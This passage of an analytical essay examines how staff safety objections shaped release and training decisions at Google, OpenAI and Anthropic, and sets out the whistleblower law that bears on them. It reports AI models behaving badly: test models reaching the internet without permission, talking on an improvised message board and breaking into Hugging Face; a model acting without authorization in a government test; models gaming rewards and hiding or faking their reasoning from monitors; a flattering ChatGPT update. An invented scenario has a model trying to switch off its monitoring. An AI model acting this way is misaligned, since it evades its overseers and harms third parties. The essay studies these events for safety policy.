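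OpenAI faced a similar accusation earlier, after it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for an alleged leak. He said that he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that he was really fired for sending the board a memo about poor security. In Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he recalls a company lawyer asking whether he and the Superalignment team were loyal to the company. This is one side's account of a single conversation, but if it is accurate, OpenAI was asking about the same quality that managers in Burris's studies found lacking in people who challenged them.

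Nobody outside the dispute knows what information the three allegedly mishandled in 2026, who received it, which written rule they broke, or whether colleagues who did the same kept their jobs. OpenAI may have good reasons for silence, because describing the information could reveal it, and employers seldom discuss personnel cases. But its silence leaves other employees to guess what they can safely do. Korbak and colleagues asked the company to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups, which it could do without disclosing anything about the three.

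### Telling retaliation from enforcement and reorganization

Retaliation means penalizing someone because they objected. Enforcement means applying a rule as the organization would have applied it to anyone, and an ordinary reorganization would have happened without the objection. All three therefore depend on the same question, which is what the organization would have done if the person had kept quiet. Several kinds of evidence can help to answer it:

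| Evidence | Points to retaliation | Points to enforcement or ordinary reorganization |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | Managers wrote or reinterpreted it after the event | It was clear and in writing beforehand |
| Other people | Only objectors received the penalty | Others who did the same received it too |
| Timing | The inquiry or plan began soon after an objection | It began before the objection, or after an unrelated event |
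| Stated reasons | They changed as critics challenged them | They match documents from before the decision |
| Who decided | Someone the objector had criticized | Someone with no stake in the dispute |
| The work afterwards | Its budget, access or right to object disappeared | Someone else does it with the same resources and authority |

No single row is decisive. Managers can use a real violation as a pretext for sidelining an objector, as Strauss probably did with Oppenheimer's 1943 lie. But an objector can also break an important rule. And if a company never dismissed objectors, anyone worried about their job would have a reason to start objecting.

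Comparison with other employees is probably the most useful evidence, but it needs care. Suppose 40 employees used an unapproved app for work and 10 of them had publicly raised safety concerns. The company dismisses three people, all from those 10. If it had picked three of the 40 at random, the chance of this would be

(10/40) × (9/39) × (8/38) ≈ 1 in 82

That looks like retaliation. But suppose the company cared only about people who had used the app to discuss confidential work with outsiders. Only 12 had, and all 10 objectors were among them, because safety researchers work with outside evaluators and most engineers do not. The chance is now

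(10/12) × (9/11) × (8/10) ≈ 55 percent

The same three dismissals would then be no evidence of bias. These figures are invented, and only OpenAI has the real ones. An independent investigator would need a list of everyone who broke the rule, including what each person disclosed and what happened to them.

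## Release and training decisions at AI companies

AI companies decide whether to train a new model and, later, whether to release it. Until 2026, almost every public dispute was about release. Then models still being tested broke into another company's computers, and safety staff began to argue about training as well.

### Anthropic's first Claude

In 2022 Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, but did not release it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei later said the company had waited about six months because it was unsure how safe the model was and did not want to start a race. OpenAI started one when it released ChatGPT on 30 November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

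There is no sign that anyone had to persuade Anthropic's managers to wait. They had left OpenAI over worries like these and now had the authority to stop a launch. Amodei thought the delay had real commercial consequences, since Claude might have had ChatGPT's success. But his interviewer had just raised the suspicion that Anthropic's mission was marketing, so he had a reason to describe the delay as a sacrifice.

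The delay failed to prevent a race, and at best postponed it from the summer to the end of November.

### Google's Bard

Google had held back its chatbot technology for years, partly because of safety concerns, until ChatGPT's success led it to change course. On 6 February 2023 Google announced a chatbot called Bard, a day before Microsoft presented one for its search engine.

In March two of the employees who reviewed Google's AI products recommended blocking the release of Bard, because they believed it made false and dangerous statements. The New York Times reported in April that their director had removed this recommendation from the risk assessment and played down the dangers. She replied that it was not the reviewers' job to say whether an experiment should proceed, and that she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added more risks to the assessment. Bloomberg reported that nearly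 7,000 people had seen an internal message in which another employee begged Google not to launch Bard. Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March.

Google said it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of these debates. But it had already called Bard experimental on 6 February, so the March assessment cannot explain the label. Earlier arguments inside the company might explain it.

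The reviewers could only advise, so their influence depended on their advice reaching senior managers intact. If the Times was right, it did not reach them intact, much as the briefing on the shuttle's O-rings lost its discussion of cold before it reached NASA's top managers. Haste also hurt Google's parent company. In February a factual error in an advertisement for Bard helped cut its market value by about $100 billion in a day.

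### GPT-4o

In December 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, a safety framework that sets out which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards or a halt. The framework required staff to test GPT-4o for such capabilities before its launch on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference.

The Washington Post reported that the safety team had only about a week to run these tests, and that the company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. According to The Wall Street Journal, a later analysis found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful. Its safety report rated the model's persuasiveness "medium", a level at which the framework allowed release.

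OpenAI's testers seem to have objected to the deadline more than to the model. No rule specified how long the required tests should take, and the executives who set the launch date also had the final decision. If OpenAI had allowed two more weeks, it would probably have lost little more than the chance to upstage Google.

### The update that made ChatGPT flatter people

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, agree with their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. A week later, the company wrote that some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off. However, the automated tests looked good, users who tried the new version liked it, and OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It launched the update despite the testers' concerns, began to withdraw it three days later and called the launch the wrong decision.

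The testers had only a hunch to set against their managers' numbers. Roger Boisjoly was in roughly the same position when NASA asked him to quantify his concern about the O-rings. The numbers were also a poor guide to this particular fault, because people tend to like flattery and their approval could not reveal it.

User complaints, rather than the testers' doubts, led OpenAI to withdraw the update. But the testers' experience did change the company's rules: OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, as grounds for blocking a launch even when it could not measure them precisely. This is a clear case of dissent changing procedure after a launch, because OpenAI admitted that it had heard the doubts and gone ahead.

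### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic had published the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy committed Anthropic to applying stricter safeguards if a model became able, for example, to help people make biological weapons, and to pausing development and release if it could not apply them. Objectors could ask whether the company had met its own conditions, much as Robert Peurifoy had asked officials about old bombs.

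On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- **Unclear thresholds.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not prove that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial did not settle the matter.
- **Politics.** Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and cared more about competitiveness.
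- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** The research organization RAND thought that nobody could yet protect a model from theft by the most capable state hackers.

Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that a footnote in the old policy let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without similar safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic begins with weaker commitments and adds stronger ones if other companies do so or if it has a clear lead. In terms of the earlier inequality, managers no longer need evidence that q is high before they can relax the rules, because the new policy is based on the assumption that it is.

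A good argument for the change is that a company that must pause when a model reaches a threshold has a reason not to admit that the model has reached it. Williams and Freund had never thought a pause likely, and on balance they preferred an honest policy to a promise Anthropic would not keep. They still regretted losing the signal a pause would have sent. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word.

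Anthropic's announcement does not mention any internal disagreement. Objectors on its staff did gain regular public reports on the risks of the company's models, and employees with ordinary clearance can now read the full versions. If managers justify going ahead partly by comparing Anthropic's risks with its rivals', the board must approve the report. But someone who wants a halt now has to make the whole case for it, whereas managers previously would have had to explain why they were not pausing.

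The policy also changes often. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions by 8 July. Revisions can improve a rule, but they make it harder to rely on in an argument.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, the models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release.

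OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) sets out who knew what:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw a model using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | After an outage, security staff opened an investigation, without knowing about the message board. They fixed some faults, and the tests later resumed |
| 11 July | Models began breaking into Hugging Face's systems |
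| 19 July | An alert led OpenAI's security staff to the activity |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach |

The team that noticed the message board had a useful warning more than six weeks before the breach. OpenAI does not say whether anyone on the team asked for a halt, so the warning may have been overlooked rather than raised as an objection and rejected. Either way, the people who handled the July outage did not know how much it mattered.

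OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about when to escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The burden of proof is now on anyone who wants to continue, as it normally was on NASA contractors before a launch. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the new monitoring requires extra computing equal to roughly 20 percent of what the monitored models use.

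### OpenAI slows Astra

On 6 August, about a week after it reportedly split up its Preparedness team, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, its next major model, had reached the "Critical" level of its safety framework. Astra had no part in the breach. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

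The next day OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It did so before deciding, in about 1 September, that Astra definitely met the definition. Thiokol's managers had treated similar uncertainty as a reason to go ahead with the launch.

On 18 August OpenAI described a wider slowdown. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August.

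*Path to Astra* (2026) explains why OpenAI thought at the time that Astra was safe enough to release. In a simulation based on the breach, an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

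These are large improvements, but roughly one trick in twelve still worked, and a test based on a known failure provides less evidence about new ones. OpenAI also set the threshold, ran the tests and decided when its safeguards were sufficient. A board committee oversaw the review of the breach. OpenAI planned to bring in government agencies and safety organizations to test Astra's capabilities, but none of these outside groups had the authority to stop the release.

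OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited group of organizations got access first and that other paying customers would get it within days. The most powerful hacking tools remained restricted to a small group of testers.

### What Anthropic was doing in August

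Anthropic said on 14 August that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. OpenAI announced its wider slowdown four days later, although Anthropic, its closest rival, had publicly declined to slow down.

But Anthropic had been slowing down too. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that around the end of August the company revealed it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. The pause followed two incidents reported in late July. In one of them, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a British government test. In its mid-August statement, Anthropic may have meant only that its rules did not require it to pause, but OpenAI could not have learned from that statement that Anthropic was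 also holding back.

Both companies acted without a guarantee from the other, which supports Fudenberg and Koh's idea that a firm facing a grave enough danger will pause out of self-interest. OpenAI did not lose its competitive position by doing so, either. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the company said Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models.

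### Did dissent slow Astra?

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that it was restricting its research systems "at the cost of research velocity", a week before the employees' *Pacing the Frontier* statement of 28 July. The statement therefore cannot have caused those restrictions, though it may have helped to prolong the hold on the largest run. Nolan quotes an X user called Roon, widely thought to work at OpenAI, who wondered whether the pauses were a success for the statement.

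OpenAI publicly cited the breach and Astra's test results as its reasons, and did not mention staff objections. Public explanations are weaker evidence than private minutes, but these fit the timing of the company's actions. OpenAI introduced the general restrictions after the breach, and restricted Astra within a day of the test results.

OpenAI based those results on expert assessments as well as automated tests, so at least some experts must have declined to vouch for the model. This is an ordinary form of internal safety dissent, and it worked because a rule written in 2023 already specified what should happen next.

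There were other possible causes:

- **The government.** A White House official told Axios, for *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. Nothing suggests that officials ordered the delay.
- **The stock listing.** OpenAI was preparing to sell shares. A delay might have sent customers to Anthropic, but a second breach would have alarmed investors more.
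- **Resignations.** Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left without a pause. He may be right, but he does not work at OpenAI.

By comparison, OpenAI kept its launch date for GPT-4o in 2024, although staff wanted more time. It had the same framework then, but there had been no breach and no model had reached "Critical". In August 2026, Anthropic no longer had a promise to pause, but it still paused some training after incidents of its own.

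Incidents seem to have been enough to stop training for a few weeks. The threshold best explains why OpenAI also restricted Astra, which had not attacked anyone. Open protest probably mattered less than the incidents or the threshold.

### The staff debate in November

By autumn many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies could safely release their newest models at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen people who knew about the debates inside the companies. They said the models had become hard or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Reinforcement learning was making the models better at cheating for a reward, and some models hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them.

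The objectors disagreed on a remedy. Some wanted the companies to keep their most capable models for internal use, perhaps while selling narrower products based on them. Others wanted to stop training new models. Not all were convinced that the problem could be solved. Executives could ignore a divided staff more easily than one with a single demand. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

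An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face breach supports this, since the model most responsible was never meant for release. Keeping models internal would also remove one way of finding faults. Amodei had told the Council on Foreign Relations that nobody truly knows what a model can do until a million people are using it. If unreleased models are the main danger, banning releases would not remove it, and the people who wanted to stop training had the more consistent, though more expensive, position.

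OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that might slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had already delayed pretraining a recent model.

### Anthropic delays its next model

Amodei gave the details six days later in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Pretraining would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Rojas (2026) adds in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to safety-related projects.

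Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. This gives staff some time to find faults before they use the model to help build its successor.

Fourteen days may be too short. At OpenAI, the first message appeared on the models' improvised board on 12 May. A team noticed the board about two weeks later, but the company didn't understand what was happening until late July.

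StanislavKrym quotes Amodei as calling Anthropic's six-week training delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is fair for Anthropic, because six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. The effect on the world may be far smaller. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or 5 to 7 percent of the 42 days Anthropic gave up.

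The gap is easy to understand. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue, and so does its rivals' work.

But even if every dangerous capability arrives on the original date, the delay could bring a large benefit if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its model harder to steal and less likely to misbehave. The forecast does not measure that benefit, and nobody outside the company can judge it yet.

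### Why Anthropic waited

The threshold explanation fits Astra but not this delay. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, and Amodei wrote that the company had only recently decided to require a higher standard. He also said that no safety or security incident had caused the delay. But the breach at Hugging Face had been one of his reasons for urging a slowdown in September, so the summer's incidents probably still influenced him.

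Amodei also had a political motive. He presented Anthropic's steps as a demonstration that it believed in the principles behind the law he was proposing. His call for Congress to slow the whole industry would be more convincing if he had already slowed his own company.

The role of the stock listing is harder to assess. Anthropic went public on 19 November, 11 days before the essay. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* had reported in August that some Anthropic investors wanted Amodei to talk less about danger, so he was probably not trying to please them. But Karpf noted in September that the company had just had two profitable quarters, and the listing then raised far more money, so Anthropic could afford to wait. Its finances better explain why the delay was possible than why Amodei wanted it.

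Staff had argued for caution before the decision. In September Anthropic's head of alignment wrote that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. The debate Mills described may also have begun before the decision. Her article cannot have influenced the decision, because Anthropic told her about the delay. Amodei did not credit any of these people.

He did write that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice. If he is right, a delay helps Anthropic attract and keep scarce researchers, and their preferences affect the decision even if nobody threatens to leave.

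The closest comparison is with Anthropic's own position in February, when it argued that the world might become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead. In November, under the same chief executive, it delayed training without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Much else had changed in those nine months, including the models, the company's finances and public opinion, so it is impossible to isolate the effect of dissent.

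It is also difficult to say who the dissenters were. Amodei had signed the employees' statement in July and called for a slowdown in September, so he needed little persuading by November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, observes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes does not, and is sometimes forced into decisions for reasons that are not obvious. A chip shortage, for instance, could also delay a training run. Private minutes or a report by the METR evaluators working inside the company would help settle the matter.

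### The decisions compared

| Decision | Who urged caution | Who could stop it | Outcome | Probable deciding factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, 2022 | Anthropic's founders | The founders | Delayed about six months | Leaders' own views |
| Bard, 2023 | Two reviewers and other staff | Senior managers | Launched | Fear of ChatGPT and Microsoft |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Safety testers | Executives and the board | Launched on schedule | Google's conference |
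| ChatGPT update, 2025 | Expert testers | OpenAI's managers | Launched, withdrawn, rules changed | Test scores, then public complaints |
| Anthropic's framework, February 2026 | No known insider | Anthropic's leaders and board | Promise to pause dropped | Rivals without similar limits |
| Astra, August 2026 | Staff and experts who assessed the model | OpenAI's executives and board | Delayed, then released with limits | The breach and the "Critical" threshold |
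| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Safety staff and Amodei | Amodei and the board | Pretraining delayed at least six weeks | Leaders' own views, with staff influence likely but unproven |

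## What safety advocates in AI companies can learn

Someone who wants to make an AI company more careful must first decide whether to work there. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, calls working at one an important option for people who want to reduce catastrophic risks, but one whose impact is "hard to assess".

### Whether to work inside at all

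*Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, an essay by a researcher about to join a lab's safety team, stresses the access that comes with working inside a lab. Staff see how the lab designs and releases models and how its internal politics work. They can also gain experience with models that nobody outside has tested, and speak before a decision is made. The staff who assessed OpenAI's Astra could decline to vouch for it while the company was still deciding what to do.

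The essay also suggests that strengthening one's own employer might be good if that lab would handle advanced AI more responsibly than its rivals. Dario Amodei's hope for a "race to the top" depends on a similar belief about Anthropic. But the essay warns that not every lab can be more responsible than its rivals, and employees have obvious reasons to believe that theirs is.

Someone who shares Geoffrey Irving's objection to working on more capable models could still take a safety job, but safety work can also speed up the race. Safety researchers helped develop training from human feedback, which made chatbots helpful enough to sell. The journalist Karen Hao has reported that Amodei, while at OpenAI, wanted to make GPT-3 as large as possible, partly to gain a lead that would leave time for safety. By her account, other companies and investors did not spend comparable sums on scaling until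 ChatGPT succeeded. If she is right, the argument that holding back would be futile was much weaker at that time than it seemed.

A safety team also gives its employer credibility with regulators and recruits, whether or not managers take its advice. Its members may drift towards the company's view, especially if they own shares. Samuel Marks's remark that Anthropic's more senior employees are more worried suggests that staff do not simply stop believing in the danger. But these employees are still building the models, so the drift may affect what they are prepared to do about it.

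Much of this dispute depends on how often an insider's objections change a decision and how much the insider's work speeds the company up. Suppose a safety researcher's work lets a lab release its models three days sooner each year, and she has a 5 percent chance each year of delaying a dangerous step by six weeks. The expected delay is 2.1 days, so on balance she speeds the lab up slightly. If that chance were above about 7 percent, she would slow it down.

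This leaves out the value of making the models safer, which is the main reason to take such a job. It also assumes the lab would not otherwise have hired someone just as good. If the lab would have, the three days do not count against her, but the replacement might have raised the same objections.

Labs could supply some of the missing evidence by reviewing all their internal objections and the outcomes, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission once did. Until they do, the case for working inside a lab depends mostly on the job. It is good for someone who runs the tests used to decide whether a model is safe to use, and weak for someone who would spend most of the week making models more capable in the hope of being heard later.

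### Six lessons from the earlier cases

**Safety advocates should seek agreement on a stopping rule before the results arrive.** The monitoring board for the torcetrapib trial had such a rule, but Thiokol's engineers did not. The rule should cover unclear results as well as bad ones, as OpenAI's rule for Astra did.

**Asking for a limited step gives managers less to lose.** Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons more easily because he could keep chemical ones. A small request can still fail, as Andrei Sakharov's did in 1962.

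**Safety advocates should put their objections and evidence in writing and send them directly to the person who decides.** Officials cannot easily deny a written warning, such as Sandia's 1974 letter about old bombs. Summaries leave out details, as the shuttle briefing on O-rings did.

**Seek an authority to stop that does not depend on the launch team.** Boeing's authorized representatives lacked that independence.

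**Find allies before the crisis.** Matthew Meselson was already a friend of Henry Kissinger's before the 1969 review.

**A threat to leave is best saved for a specific demand.** OpenAI's staff had a specific demand when they threatened to leave in November 2023, but Jacob Coxon did not have one when he left Anthropic.

### An invented example: ten days before a release

An AI company plans to release a model on 20 March. Customers will be able to chat with it or leave it to work unattended on their computers. On 10 March the safety lead learns from a test that the model tried to switch off its monitoring three times in 200 simulated unattended jobs. Everyone expects a rival to launch a similar product on 24 March.

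The company considers a rate below 2 percent tolerable, because other safeguards should be able to catch that few attempts. The model's rate in the test was 1.5 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 4.3 percent. If the true rate were exactly 2 percent, a test of this size would produce three or fewer attempts 43 percent of the time. The result does not show whether the model is safe or dangerous, so whoever has the burden of proof will lose the argument.

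Another 800 runs would take until 26 March. If the model made at most 12 attempts across all 1,000 runs, the company could be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 2 percent.

Managers estimate that the extra tests would avert $15 million of expected harm, after allowing for what the rival might do. They would refuse to postpone the whole release until 26 March, because that would cost $60 million. But almost all the danger comes from unattended work, and holding back only that feature would cost $8 million, which is worth paying even by the managers' own figures.

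| Lesson | If the safety lead ignored it | If she followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping rule | The launch director asks her to prove that the model is dangerous, and she can't | A rule from January requires 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 2 percent, so unattended work must wait |
| Bounded step | She asks to postpone everything, at a cost of $60 million | She asks for six more days for one feature, at a cost of $8 million |
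| Written objection | The chief executive hears that the tests went mostly well | The chief executive reads a one-page memo with the counts, the request and the result that would satisfy her |
| Independent authority | The launch director decides, and his bonus depends on the date | A safety officer who reports to the board must approve unattended work |
| Allies | She spends half of the ten days looking for someone to check the test | A team that agreed in January to check worrying results does so in two days |
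| Threat to leave | She says she may resign over the company's attitude to safety | She and five colleagues tell managers they will resign if unattended work starts before the tests end |

By 10 March it is probably too late to write a rule or create an independent safety officer, because managers would see either as a way to stop this launch. She can still narrow her request, write the memo and talk to colleagues. If the rule and the officer are already in place, she may never need to mention resigning.

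Suppose the company agrees and the model makes nine attempts in the 1,000 runs. The company has spent $8 million on a false alarm and releases the feature on 26 March, two days after the rival's launch. Because the safety lead wrote down beforehand what result would satisfy her, she can accept it without embarrassment, and managers have reason to trust her next warning.

### Whistleblower law in December 2026

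If managers refuse, a safety lead may want to tell someone outside the company. California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, protects some of these reports. The European Union has broader rules. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, would add federal protection but is not law.

| | SB 53 | EU Whistleblowing Directive | Proposed US act |
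|---|---|---|---|
| Who it protects | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. Existing law protects any employee who reports a violation of law | Employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former staff, if EU law governs the relationship | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they can report | Certain dangers of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and violations of SB 53 | Violations of EU law, including the AI Act since 2 August 2026 | Violations of federal law, failure to deal with a "substantial and specific danger", and security flaws that could let someone steal advanced AI |
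| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with authority to act | The company, public authorities and, in some situations, the public | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, and managers or colleagues with authority to act |
| What it leaves out | Contractors, outside evaluators, and disclosure to the public | National security matters and perhaps risks from models used only inside a company | Disclosure to the press or the public |

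SB 53 protects whistleblowers only when the danger they report meets a high threshold. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the threshold seems to exclude a risk of 49 deaths, and that the harm from a new kind of AI failure is hard to calculate. An employee who had warned in June 2026 that OpenAI's models might break into another company would probably not have met that threshold. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed who is eligible for protection.

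The more useful part of SB 53 may be its protection for employees who report violations. Large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish, and any employee can report a breach. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company broke a rule, but does not have to estimate how many people could die. A precise stopping rule therefore gives objectors legal protection as well as a better argument. Employees have less to report when a company replaces a firm promise with a vague one, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

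Under SB 53's section on retaliation, published by FindLaw, an employee who sues must show that a protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share reports and responses with directors every quarter. The state can fine retaliation at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for such companies, so a lawsuit by the employee is the more serious deterrent.

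The European rules are more generous. Koivula and Koch, in a guide to the directive, explain that people can report to a public authority without first telling their employer. They can go public if they have reported a violation and nobody has dealt with it properly within three months, or in some cases six. They can go public immediately if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public, or that reporting to an authority would expose them to retaliation. As in California, the employer has to show that any punishment had another cause. Member states have written these rules into national law differently, so protection is less certain in some countries.

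Safety advocates can send reports to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models. The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports in any EU language and lets the office ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Since August the office has been able to act on what it learns. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the office's powers to demand documents, examine models, require corrections, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

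An engineer in San Francisco can also use the EU AI Office's whistleblowing channel. AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, advised on the channel. Its *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) notes that the EU's protection against retaliation applies only to people whose contracts are under EU law, so the engineer would have to rely on anonymity and whatever protection American law offers.

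The proposed US act would close some of these gaps, because it covers contractors and sets no minimum number of deaths. Successful claimants would get their jobs back and receive double back pay. But *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that it is unclear whether the bill would stop a company from taking back a former employee's shares. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, which backed down after press coverage. In June 2026, while the bill was still in committee, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

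### Confidentiality and outside experts

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects an employee who sends confidential test results to a journalist or an independent safety researcher. SB 53 bars companies from using contracts to block protected reports to the authorities, but other confidentiality terms still apply. The EU directive allows people to reveal trade secrets only if doing so is necessary to expose a violation and serves the public interest.

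Outside evaluators are often best able to check a worrying result, but OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026 show how dangerous it can be for safety staff to rely on an informal understanding about talking to them. Before a dispute begins, a safety lead should get written permission that names the outside groups, the subjects she may discuss with them and the apps she may use.

Koivula and Koch advise people to see a lawyer before disclosing anything and to use encrypted apps for conversations with lawyers and support groups. This advice is sensible, but it does not authorize anyone to use those apps to share company secrets with other researchers.

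### Where the comparison with older cases breaks down

AI researchers have no measure of a model's danger as widely agreed on as the deaths and heart attacks counted in drug trials. In the invented example, the 2 percent rate applies to simulated jobs, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently with real customers. A stopping rule is still better than an argument under pressure, but it can be based on the wrong measure. Safety staff therefore also need a way to object when a model passes every test but still worries them, as some of OpenAI's testers did before the release of the update that flattered users.

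An AI model can do damage before its release, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. This makes it more like the old bombs that worried Robert Peurifoy than like Challenger, whose breakup NASA could have prevented by not launching, or Vioxx, which could harm only people who took it. Safety advocates who concentrate on the release date may object too late, so they need stopping rules for training and internal use as well.

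*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft bill, the SAFE AI Act, that would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before even internal use. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. But most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months, while OpenAI released Astra 27 days after restricting it.

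Peurifoy had sixteen years to win his argument, and Meselson had six. Patience and repetition are less useful when the model in dispute may be obsolete within months. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* reports that the AI Office aims to give whistleblowers feedback within three months, which would be far too late for someone with ten days. But a lab that releases models this often soon faces a similar decision again, so an objector who loses one decision can work on getting a rule written for the next model.
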